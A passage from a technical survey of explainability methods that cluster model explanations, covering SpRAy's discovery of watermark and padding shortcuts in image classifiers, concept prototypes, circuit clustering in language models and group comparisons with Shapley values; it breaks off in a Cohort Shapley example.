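This sum is zero only if each pair of linked heatmaps has the same number in v. The numbers can then differ only between parts of the graph that have no links to each other, so L has exactly one zero eigenvalue for each of these parts.

### Four heatmaps in two pairs

Suppose heatmaps A and B have a link, C and D have a link, and there are no others. The Laplacian is

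| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros correspond to the two pairs, and their lists are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Reading the lists column by column gives heatmaps A and B the new coordinates (1, 0), and heatmaps C and D the new coordinates (0, 1). Any ordinary clustering method, such as K-means, can separate these points. This procedure is called spectral clustering, and the new coordinates are the spectral embedding.

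Real groups usually have a few links between them. The next table shows the effect of adding a link between B and C, either weak or as strong as the others.

| Strength of the link between B and C | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.10, 2, 2.10 |
| 1 | 0, 0.59, 2, 3.41 |

With the weak link, the second eigenvalue is no longer zero, but it is still far below the third. This gap, called an eigengap, suggests two groups. With the strong link, the gap is much less distinct. To estimate the number of groups, the user counts the eigenvalues before the first large gap.

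If the first large gap comes after the first eigenvalue, there is only one group, a result the silhouette score can't produce. The number of nearest neighbours each heatmap links to, k, limits how small a group can be. If k is six, a group of six or fewer heatmaps must have links to heatmaps outside it, so it can't form a separate part of the graph.

In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues use a version of L that adjusts for the number of links, so they can compare classes of different sizes. They also draw the result with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map.

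### Four ways to recognise a horse

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier, an older method, compares small patches of an image with 256 typical patterns, summarises the results for eight areas of the image, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

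Their heatmaps were very different. The network's heatmaps for horses formed a single group, as did the photographs themselves. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps formed four clusters, in which the relevance fell on

- a horse and its rider
- a source tag in upright pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in wide pictures.

The source tag is a small copyright notice from a website with horse pictures. It appears at the bottom of about a fifth of the horse images, and nobody noticed it when the benchmark was set up. The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so this result shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut.

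They also tested the shortcut directly by removing the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. The Fisher vector classifier also detected a horse in a picture of a sports car in a meadow after they pasted the tag onto it. These are single examples, but the classifier also found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the tag than in those without it.

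Heatmaps were needed to find out whether the classifiers used hurdles to recognise horses. Both classifiers recognised horses better in pictures with hurdles, but the heatmaps indicate that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles themselves. The network relied on the horses and the riders' knees, and it did well on these pictures because they often show a horse from the front in mid-jump.

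However, two of the four clusters come from the same tag, so the number of clusters does not equal the number of strategies. SpRAy probably separated these two because it fits portrait and landscape images into the same square grid, which changes the tag's shape and position.

### An aeroplane shortcut that people had missed

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster contained heatmaps with high relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image.

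The cause was the padding the researchers had added to make each photograph square, as the network requires. They had filled the empty space by repeating the photograph's border pixels. For a wide photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this adds plain blue bands above and below.

To check this explanation, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the space in other ways and measured the change in the network's score for "aeroplane". Every alternative lowered the average score on aeroplane pictures. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it less than random colours or cropping to a square did. On pictures without aeroplanes, a suitable plain colour raised the score, while noise, cropping or mirrored image content lowered it. Plain borders had a stronger effect above and below the picture than at the sides.

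This is better evidence than the heatmaps alone, because it shows that changing the border changes the prediction. Most of the relevance still fell on the aeroplanes, so the network used the border as well as the aeroplanes.

### Searching a thousand classes

Reading the eigenvalues by hand is manageable for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore ranks the classes automatically. It clusters each class's spectral embedding several times, with different numbers of clusters, and each time measures how far apart the clusters are relative to the spread within them. The average of these measurements is the class's separability score. Every cluster counts equally in the distance between clusters, so even a small one can raise the score if it lies far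 from the rest.

They first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, they coloured 20% of its images and trained a separate network. They then coloured all the test images to see whether this misled the network. The score was high for 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, accuracy fell from 98% to 99% on uncoloured test images to below 30% on coloured ones. The score was near zero for 8, even though that network also tended to mistake coloured digits for an 8, so a low score doesn't rule out a shortcut.

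For ImageNet, Anders and colleagues used the VGG16 network. To check the ranking, they looked for shortcuts by eye in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, the classes with apparent shortcuts tended to rank above the others. In the other two sets, shortcuts appeared only sporadically and the ranking was no better than chance. The researchers could compare the ranking only with their own judgement of what counts as a shortcut.

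The table gives some of the clusters they found.

| Class | What the pictures in the cluster share |
|---|---|
| Garbage truck | a watermark in the bottom left corner |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre |
| Stole (a kind of shawl) | the head of a mannequin |
| Laptop | nearly the same computer lid, drawn from the same angle on a white background |
| Mountain bike | a grey border and a watermark |
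| Swimming trunks | a man's bare upper body |

Anders and colleagues added several of these shortcuts to every test image in a subset of 100 classes, and some affected accuracy more than others. Accuracy collapsed when they added the pattern of jigsaw pieces from the class "jigsaw puzzle". Further training that taught the network to ignore the pattern brought accuracy back to about 50%. The same kind of training clearly helped with the Chinese characters. The garbage-truck watermark had little effect on accuracy even without this training. It may still raise the score for "garbage truck", since accuracy changes only if the watermark outweighs everything else in the picture.

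The jigsaw example also shows that an influential feature is not always a shortcut. The outlines of the pieces make a picture a jigsaw puzzle, and in many images in the class they are the only sign that it is one. The problem arises when the same pattern appears over a picture of something else.

The team also tried to find shortcuts without heatmaps, by looking for outliers in a network's activations. They added a small grey patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. An outlier score ranked the patched pictures above the others barely more often than chance. But the score worked perfectly when the patched pictures came from other classes and were mislabelled "aeroplane". The network still represents a patched aeroplane as an aeroplane, so it is hard to single out. The team didn't run SpRAy on the same pictures, so the experiment doesn't show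 that heatmaps would have done better.

### Software for exploring the clusters

*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes three open-source tools that cover the whole procedure. Zennit computes heatmaps for networks written with the PyTorch library. CoRelAy runs the later steps, such as spectral clustering with different numbers of clusters, and stores intermediate results so that users can change one setting without repeating every step. ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser, where users can select a group of points on a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps and compare the corresponding pictures and heatmaps. They can also save a selection and share it.

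### Labelling rare groups

Many methods for removing a shortcut need to know which images contain it, and SpRAy's clusters could provide these labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested this under difficult conditions, with few images and very few exceptions to the shortcut.

They used five sets of images, each with two classes and a known shortcut:

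- **Squares.** The task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling.** The task is to recognise a smile, and the shortcut is how opaque a watermark is.
- **CelebA Blond.** The task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender.
- **Camelyon17.** The task is to detect breast cancer in tissue, and the shortcut is the colour tint, which differs between two hospitals.
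- **Follicles.** The task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the shortcut is their size.

The first four sets had two versions each, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of the images in each class, leaving 10 exceptions per class. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split and the other had 10 exceptions. Follicles had one version, with only its natural imbalance, making nine datasets in total.

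The networks relied heavily on these shortcuts. On the symmetric Squares data, a network reached 97.5% accuracy on validation images with the same imbalance. Its accuracy was 51.1% when all four combinations of square and background were equally common, and 1.8% on the worst combination.

Delzer and Bender obtained usable labels for five of the nine datasets. They got no usable labels for either version of CelebA Blond or for asymmetric CelebA Smiling, and got them for only one of the two classes in symmetric Camelyon17. The table shows how well SpRAy identified the groups of exceptions, with counts calculated from the published percentages. Each group actually contains 10 images.

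| Dataset | Group of exceptions | Images assigned to it | Correctly assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 |
| | bright square, bright background | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | bright square, dark background | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | no smile, opaque watermark | 30 | 6 |
| | smile, faint watermark | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | cancer, first hospital | 11 | 8 |
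| Camelyon17, asymmetric | cancer, second hospital | 11 | 9 |

The worst result, for unsmiling people with an opaque watermark, was a published accuracy of only 20%. SpRAy found 6 of the 10 images but put 24 others in the same group. Large groups could be difficult too. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the healthy tissue came equally from both hospitals, and only about two-thirds of its labels were right.

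The watermark result is surprising because SpRAy separated the horse tag well. But the tag was either present or absent, and it appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures. In CelebA Smiling, every picture has a watermark whose opacity varies continuously, and only 2% of each class are exceptions.

### How the labels affected the corrections

Delzer and Bender used the labels in four correction methods, and compared the results with those for the true labels:

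- **Deep Feature Reweighting** retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group DRO** trains the network with more weight on the groups where it does worst.
- **P-ClArC** removes the direction associated with the shortcut from the network's activations.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

The next table shows the average improvement over the five datasets with usable labels. Accuracy here is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, so rare groups count as much as common ones.

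| Method | Gain with true labels | Gain with SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 5.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Group DRO | 7.3 points | 6.5 points |
| P-ClArC | 13.9 points | 10.7 points |
| RR-ClArC | 15.4 points | 12.1 points |

On average, the SpRAy labels preserved about three-quarters of the benefit, excluding the four datasets for which SpRAy didn't produce usable labels. Some results were much worse than this average. On Follicles, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's.

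Label errors can't explain all of these differences. SpRAy's labels were almost perfect on both symmetric and asymmetric Squares, yet compared with using the true labels, RR-ClArC did 7 points better with them on symmetric Squares and P-ClArC did 9 points worse on asymmetric Squares. Delzer and Bender had to choose each method's settings using validation data with only two images from each rare group, so chance strongly influenced which version they selected.

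A fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, improved accuracy by 21.3 points on the same five datasets without group labels. It generates altered images that change the network's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has also changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but here it was a network trained on balanced data. The comparison therefore somewhat favours this method, because the other methods did not use that data.

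### When SpRAy finds a different pattern

In some of the failures, SpRAy found clear clusters that were unrelated to the intended shortcut. In symmetric Camelyon17, it separated images with a black bar across them, which happened to occur only in images of healthy tissue. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped people by background colour instead of gender.

These clusters count as errors in the comparison with the true labels, but they may reflect other features that the networks used. Delzer and Bender suspect that the background happened to correlate with hair colour in their small sample. They had no labels for these other features, so they couldn't test whether the networks depended on them.

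Even for the intended shortcut, the true labels record what is in the picture, not what the network relied on. Given two pictures with an opaque watermark, a network might classify one by the watermark and the other by the person's mouth. SpRAy should then separate the two pictures, but comparing its groups with the true labels would count this as a mistake. The accuracy figures therefore measure how useful SpRAy is for labelling images, and only indirectly how well it describes the network.

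### Position and the choice of layer

Many of SpRAy's clearest successes involve features that stay in one place, such as corner tags, watermarks and borders. A feature that moves around the image can produce several clusters or none. For example, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a network playing the video game Pinball. In one phase, the network kept sending the ball up and down through the same target. SpRAy split this single strategy into two clusters, one with the ball high on the screen and one with the ball low.

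One remedy is to compute the relevance at a deeper layer instead of at the pixels. Neurons in deeper layers tend to respond to larger patterns, such as a face, and depend less on their exact position. In the ImageNet study, Anders and colleagues found that the laptop and mountain-bike clusters separated best at the pixels, while the clusters in the class "swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer, where the cluster of bare upper bodies appeared.

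There is no reliable rule for choosing the layer. Delzer and Bender found by trial and error that an intermediate layer worked best for Squares, and that one of the last two layers they tried usually worked best for Camelyon17, Follicles and CelebA Smiling. Clearer heatmaps did not guarantee better clusters. On the CelebA pictures, heatmaps that were easy to interpret often led to poor groups, while rough-looking heatmaps for Squares worked well. Good clusters seem to depend on heatmaps being consistent within a group and different between groups.

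### The judgement that remains

SpRAy can sort the heatmaps, but a person has to decide which clusters are worth investigating. For the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of 32 clusters showed ordinary examples, and the cluster of bare upper bodies came third. Another difficulty is that the photographs in the laptop cluster are so alike that their heatmaps would probably be similar whatever the network relied on. Clustering the photographs as well helps to identify such cases, because a group that appears only in the heatmaps, like the horse tag, can't be explained by the photographs' overall similarity.

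In Delzer and Bender's experiments, four automatic clustering methods almost never gave usable labels, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. The researchers instead had to outline the groups by hand in ViRelAy, comparing several two-dimensional maps. UMAP, an alternative to t-SNE, separated the groups more sharply but often split the largest one into pieces, which someone who didn't know how many strategies to expect could mistake for additional ones.

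Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for, but still needed extensive tuning to find it in some datasets. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their labels.

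## Finding groups from a network's internal concepts

SpRAy can split a single strategy into several clusters when the feature behind it appears in different places in different images. Other methods avoid this problem by comparing what the network detected instead of where.

Most image networks allow this comparison because their layers are convolutional. Each layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel, so a channel that responds to wheels does so wherever they appear. If its relevance to the prediction is 0.6 at the left edge of one photograph, 0.6 at the right edge of another, and zero elsewhere, summing it over all positions gives 0.6 for both, and the distance between them is zero. But the sum discards location, so it may hide a shortcut such as the plain blue bands around the aeroplanes, which could look the same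 as ordinary sky.

### What counts as a concept

In this work, a concept is a channel in a chosen layer or, more generally, a direction, meaning a weighted combination of channels. A channel or direction may not match a single human idea. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a channel that detects faint watermarks in pictures of safes, whistles, mops and can openers, and also helps the network recognise pumas by their whiskers. Researchers often find directions by training a linear classifier to separate examples with and without a concept, but *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that such a classifier can be accurate while relying on features that merely accompany the concept.

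To interpret a channel, Achtibat and colleagues collect the images in which it contributed most to a prediction and highlight the parts responsible. A person then decides what these parts have in common. In a user study, people judged from explanations whether a black border around an image had influenced a network. With concept explanations, they detected the influence in 89.1% of cases where it existed and ruled it out in 72.6% of cases where it didn't. With Grad-CAM, the best of four ordinary heatmap methods, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. However, participants rated the concept explanations as the least clear.

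### Why activation is not the same as use

A channel's activation measures how strongly it responds to an image, and its relevance measures how much that response contributes to a particular prediction. Achtibat and colleagues compared several channels that respond to buttons. Channels for round buttons supported the prediction "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while a channel for keyboard keys did the reverse. Another channel responded to the buttons but had little or no effect on either prediction.

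The table illustrates this with made-up numbers for a picture of a remote control. In this example, the network multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are 2, −2 and 0 for "remote control" and −2, 2 and 0 for "laptop".

| Channel | Activation | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round buttons | 3 | 6 | −6 |
| Keyboard keys | 1 | −2 | 2 |
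| Mixed buttons | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Clustering by activation would give weight to the mixed-button channel, although it has no effect on either score.

### Prototypical Concept-based Explanations

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, group predictions by concept relevance. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), handles one class at a time:

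1. For each training image in the class, use layer-wise relevance propagation to compute the relevance of every channel in a chosen layer, and add it up over all positions.
2. Divide each channel's score by the sum of the absolute scores. Unlike GAM's normalisation, this keeps the signs.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the resulting lists of scores, called concept relevance vectors.

The density of this mixture of overlapping clouds at a vector ν is

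p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ)

Here λᵢ is the share of cloud i, and the shares add up to 1. The centre of the cloud is μᵢ, and the covariance matrix Cᵢ records how much the relevance of each concept varies and which concepts vary together. With n concepts, each cloud has the density

N(ν; μ, C) = exp(−½ (ν − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ν − μ)) / √((2π)ⁿ det C)

Each centre is a prototype, a typical way the network uses the concepts to predict the class. A centre is an average and may not match any real image, so PCX displays the training image closest to it.

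For a new prediction, the log-likelihood log p(ν) measures how typical the prediction is for the class. The cloud with the highest density at ν gives the closest prototype, and the difference ν − μ shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. For one picture of a flamingo, for example, the closest prototype was a flamingo standing in water. Water contributed more than usual to the prediction, and the colour red less.

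The covariance matrix lets PCX detect unusual combinations. Suppose the relevance of red usually falls when the relevance of water rises, with a correlation of −0.9. A prediction with water one standard deviation above average and red one below is as far from the centre in a straight line as a prediction with both one above. But the squared distance in the exponent is 1.05 for the first and 20 for the second, which makes the second's density about 13,000 times lower.

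Estimating these correlations requires a lot of data. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so one covariance matrix contains 131,328 distinct values. The bird dataset CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per species, too few to compute C⁻¹ without a numerical correction. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few data points.

### Choosing the number of prototypes

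The user sets the number of prototypes. With one prototype for "fireboat", PCX shows a boat spraying water. With more, it separates boats that are spraying from those that aren't. With eight prototypes for "hen", it has separate prototypes for brown, white and black hens.

Adding prototypes makes each one easier to interpret because its relevance is concentrated on fewer concepts. It also improves the detection of unusual predictions, but the prototypes change more when researchers refit them to different subsets of the data. The number of prototypes therefore sets the level of detail and doesn't measure how many strategies the network has.

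### Relevance compared with activation

To test whether PCX can recover known groups, Dreyer and colleagues pooled images from eight related classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and fitted eight prototypes. They measured how often PCX assigned held-out images to the right prototype, where chance is 12.5%. They also measured how well the likelihood separated these images from images of five other classes in the same family. This score is an AUC, the probability that a random image from the eight classes has a higher likelihood than a random image from the other five, so chance is 50%.

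| Measure | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prototype, relevance | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| Correct prototype, average activation | 24.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Outsider detection, relevance | 70.9% | 78.8% | 82.8% |
| Outsider detection, average activation | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.2% |

Relevance did much better, but the test may be biased towards it. The relevance vectors for a lion and a tiger could differ simply because they explain the scores of different classes, as with LIME's explanations of the iris species. PCX is meant to find groups within one class, where relevance has no such advantage.

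The gap was smaller in a different test, in which the researchers switched off the most important channels of the closest prototype and measured the fall in the class score. For VGG-16, ranking channels by relevance gave a result of 12.2, and ranking them by average activation gave 11.1.

### Shortcuts and ordinary mistakes

PCX can find shortcuts both in prototypes and in groups of predictions far from them. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept of the prototype was the Chinese watermark that SpRAy had also found. One group of unusual predictions came from pictures of cats sitting in cartons, where features of the cats contributed to the prediction "carton". When the researchers increased the number of prototypes, this group received its own. The network was confident that these pictures showed cartons, but one would have to remove the cats to measure how much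 they raised the score.

Other prototypes revealed errors in the data, including tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car", a class meant for railway carriages. Some reflected poor image quality. For "Windsor tie", the network relied on a concept for blur because many training pictures had low resolution.

Likelihood is limited as a safety check because predictions that rely on a shortcut look normal if the shortcut is common in the training data. In the tie example, a blurry picture from an unrelated dataset counted as an ordinary tie because the network had used blur in the usual way.

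Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether PCX could detect images from different datasets. The table gives the average AUC across three networks and four such datasets.

| Method | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0% | 87.2% | 99.1% |
| PCX, straight-line distance | 97.1% | 80.9% | 98.8% |
| Energy, based on all class scores | 87.4% | 89.5% | 99.6% |
| Highest predicted probability | 92.0% | 85.5% | 95.9% |
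| Mahalanobis distance between activations | 80.8% | 64.7% | 84.3% |

PCX was best on the bird data, while Energy was slightly better on the other two datasets. Most of PCX's lead over Energy on the birds came from EfficientNet, where Energy averaged only 71%. On the other two networks the lead was about 3 points. PCX used only one prototype per class in these tests, so they don't show that dividing a class into groups improves detection.

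### Cars in a flood

Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026) extended PCX to networks that locate objects in drone images in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*. The four prototypes they fitted to a car detector represented white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The blurry group covered 11% of the training samples, and its average relevance pointed in almost the opposite direction from the overall average. This suggests detections in this group should be trusted less.

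Heydari and colleagues conclude that the detector has four strategies, but they had chosen that number themselves. They also used one of the network's first layers, which typically detect simple features such as edges and colours, so groups based on colour are unsurprising. A deeper layer might divide the cars differently.

In one case, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX flagged the detection as unusual because the concept "white vehicle side windows" had contributed too much. One example doesn't show how many errors PCX would catch or how many correct detections it would flag. The researchers also switched channels off and on in order of importance and found that ranking them by activation was only slightly better than ordering them randomly.

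### Maps of activations

An activation atlas gives an overview of what a layer represents without starting from particular predictions. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million ImageNet photographs through the InceptionV1 network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged these activations on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the activations in each cell. For each average, they generated an image that would produce similar activations. The map of a middle layer has areas for animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit.

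Each cell groups similar image patches, so one photograph could contribute to several cells if the researchers sampled more of its positions. The map shows what the network can represent, but not which patterns determined a prediction. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues therefore separately estimate how much each cell raises the score for each class, averaged over the contexts in which the patches appeared.

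Using these estimates, they found a pattern that seemed to respond to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network's prediction changed to "great white shark". They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the network predicted the intended class for about two in five images. These tests provide evidence that the network uses such patterns in its predictions, which the map alone cannot provide.

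The groups also depend on the size of the grid, and averaging can hide important features. The researchers tried K-means and other clustering methods, but found the resulting images harder to interpret.

### Rules about named parts

Channels still need a person to interpret them. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, instead use parts that people have already named, such as a bird's head, wing and beak. Their method, GEPC, has four steps:

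1. Divide each image into small segments and search for minimal sets of segments that preserve at least 90% of the network's score for the class when the rest of the image is blurred.
2. Match the segments to a similar image with labelled parts, using the network's internal features, and copy the labels. For the bird and car datasets, people labelled only 15% of the images.
3. Turn each set into a rule, such as "head, wing and beak".
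4. Repeatedly choose the rule that covers the most remaining images.

An image can have several sufficient sets, so it may satisfy several rules. GEPC assigns it to the first one in the list.

On 158 ImageNet classes with known parts, the copied labels were correct for 84.3% of segments on average. If errors were independent, all the labels in a set of three segments would be correct about 60% of the time.

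Rathore and Tadepalli measured coverage on held-out images, using ResNet-50 and five splits of the data. Rules about relations, such as "head above body", covered more images than lists of parts on the bird and car datasets but fewer on ImageNet. A relation can cover more images partly because it combines several lists. For example, "head above body" applies whether or not the tail was also needed. Rathore and Tadepalli removed relations involving the background because they considered them uninformative, although many shortcuts would appear there. Removing these relations lowered coverage.

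Coverage doesn't measure how well a rule predicts the network's output. The same parts may be sufficient for several species, so "head and wing" can cover every picture of a bee-eater without distinguishing bee-eaters from other birds.

### Grouping a language model's predictions

Research on language models is newer, and the methods differ in what they cluster. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) groups prompts by the connections inside the model that contribute to each answer. Researchers usually average these contributions over a whole dataset to find a circuit, a small part of the model that reproduces its behaviour on a task. A circuit's faithfulness score is 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with the circuit's components disabled.

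The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on simple addition and on questions about which object is in which box.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works well on both tasks, although neither separate circuit works on the other's task. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so a circuit can score highly on the whole dataset even when it combines two different mechanisms.

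To separate such mechanisms, Rai and colleagues record which connections account for 99% of the total contribution to each answer, compress each record to 20 numbers, and cluster the results with K-means. In all three mixtures of tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Clustering the text of the prompts might have given the same result, since the tasks look so different.

Variants of the same task provide a harder test. In 136 comparisons between variants, both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43, and neither did in seven. For these seven pairs, between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits found from the clusters worked on clearly different variants in four of the seven pairs and showed a weaker difference in a fifth, while circuits from random groups showed a difference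 in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also set the number of clusters to the number of variants, which a user would not normally know.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) groups individual next-word predictions. For each one, it estimates how the model's attention heads, which pass information between words, would respond if that word followed that context slightly more often in the training data. The method found 510 clusters in 780,000 predictions by Pythia-14M. An asterisk used for multiplication falls in a different cluster from one used for formatting, while "will", "must" and "should" share a cluster when they follow a subject.

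About half of the clusters (259) matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger model, Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The clusters also remained closer together than random groups in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering those larger models directly produced only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues have not shown that the method works for the largest current models.

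Different answers to the same prompt can also form groups. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions from Qwen3-8B. They clustered the answers by both their meaning and the internal features that contributed to them, minimising

H + β[γDₘ + (1 − γ)Dₐ]

H is higher when there are more clusters of similar size, and Dₘ and Dₐ measure how much meaning and attributions, respectively, vary within clusters. A larger β produces more clusters, and γ sets the importance of meaning. For a question about who sang a song, the coarsest clusters reflected the style of the answer, such as whether it described a band, while the named artists varied widely.

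This method had a lower combined spread than K-means on meaning or attributions alone in 94% of settings. This is weak evidence for combining meaning and attributions, because the method directly minimises the combined spread. In one setting that gave most of the weight to attributions, K-means on attributions alone had three times as much spread in the attributions as this method. Something other than combining the two, such as the choice of distance, must explain much of that difference.

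A more informative test changed the model's computation. Cho and colleagues took a typical answer from each cluster, strengthened or weakened its 5 or 10 most important features, and measured the shift in the model's preference for other answers in the cluster. The correlation between the strength of the change and the shift in preference was 0.20 to 0.35. It was 0.10 to 0.22 when they took the features from a random answer in the same cluster, and −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based only on meaning. Grouping by attributions therefore helped find features that influence the answers, but the effect was modest.

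## Comparing which features matter in different groups of people

Most of the groups discussed so far come from the model's own behaviour, but people often want to compare groups defined outside the model, such as patients at two hospitals, new and experienced drivers, or defendants of different races. Finding these groups doesn't require clustering or a search for rules. Comparing them is difficult, though, because a feature can have a higher importance score in one group than in another even when the model treats both groups alike.

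### Setting up the comparison

A sound comparison has four steps:

1. Fix the groups before computing any explanations. An analyst who tries ten age limits for "young drivers" and keeps the one with the biggest contrast will find a contrast even in noise.
2. Choose the reference distribution. A common reference, which pools all the groups, asks why a person's prediction differs from the average for everyone. A separate reference for each group asks why it differs from the average for that person's own group.
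3. Compute each feature's importance in each group, and the uncertainty of the difference between groups.
4. Compare the groups, and check whether their members' feature values could explain the difference.

A bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in the difference between groups. The analyst draws a new sample of people from each group with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, resampled patients instead of images because two X-ray views of one patient aren't independent. Long lists of features need a stricter threshold, since 20 comparisons at the 95% level produce about one false difference on average when the groups don't differ.

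This interval accounts only for which people happen to be in the sample. Retraining the model can also change the result. In one of Jaheen's analyses, the difference between groups varied as much between training runs as between three types of network.

### One rule, two rankings

Suppose a model computes a heart-risk score as

f = 0.5 × age + 10 × smoker,

where "smoker" is 1 or 0. Hospitals A and B have equal numbers of patients, and half the patients at each hospital smoke, whatever their age. The patients at A are 30, 40 or 50 years old in equal numbers, and those at B are 50, 70 or 90. An extra year adds 0.5 points for everyone, so the model applies the same rule at both hospitals.

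With marginal replacement values, the Shapley value of age is 0.5 × (age − average age in the reference). The average age is 55 in the common reference, and 40 and 70 in the separate references.

| Measure | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one extra year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value of age, separate references | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value of age, common reference | 7.5 | 9.2 |
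| Mean absolute Shapley value of smoking, either reference | 5 | 5 |
| Mean signed Shapley value of age, common reference | −7.5 | 7.5 |

With separate references, smoking ranks above age at hospital A but below it at hospital B. This difference arises because ages at B are twice as spread out, though a reader could easily mistake it for two different rules. With the common reference, age ranks first at both hospitals.

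The signed averages in the last row differ by 15 points, which equals the gap in average risk between the hospitals. A common reference is therefore useful for explaining that gap, and separate references for learning what distinguishes the patients within each hospital.

To find out whether the model's rule differs, an analyst can compare ICE curves over the same range of values. The ranges have to match because a curved effect can be steeper between 50 and 90 than between 30 and 50 without any interaction. In this example, only 50-year-olds appear at both hospitals, so most of the comparison would rely on artificial patients, such as a 90-year-old version of someone at hospital A.

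### Cohort Shapley

One method avoids artificial people altogether. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, proposed Cohort Shapley, which averages the model's predictions for people who are actually in the data. For a person t and a set S of features, the cohort C(S) contains everyone who is similar to t on every feature in S. "Similar" means equal for categories and within a chosen distance for numbers. The value of S is

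v(S) = (average prediction in C(S)) − (average prediction for everyone).

The usual Shapley formula then divides v(all features) among the features.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, giving 80 points to applicants with a high income and 20 to the others. There are ten applicants from two neighbourhoods:

| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4 applicants | 1 applicant |
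| South | 1 applicant | 4 applicants |

For an applicant from North with a high income, the values are:

| Features in S | Cohort | Average prediction | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
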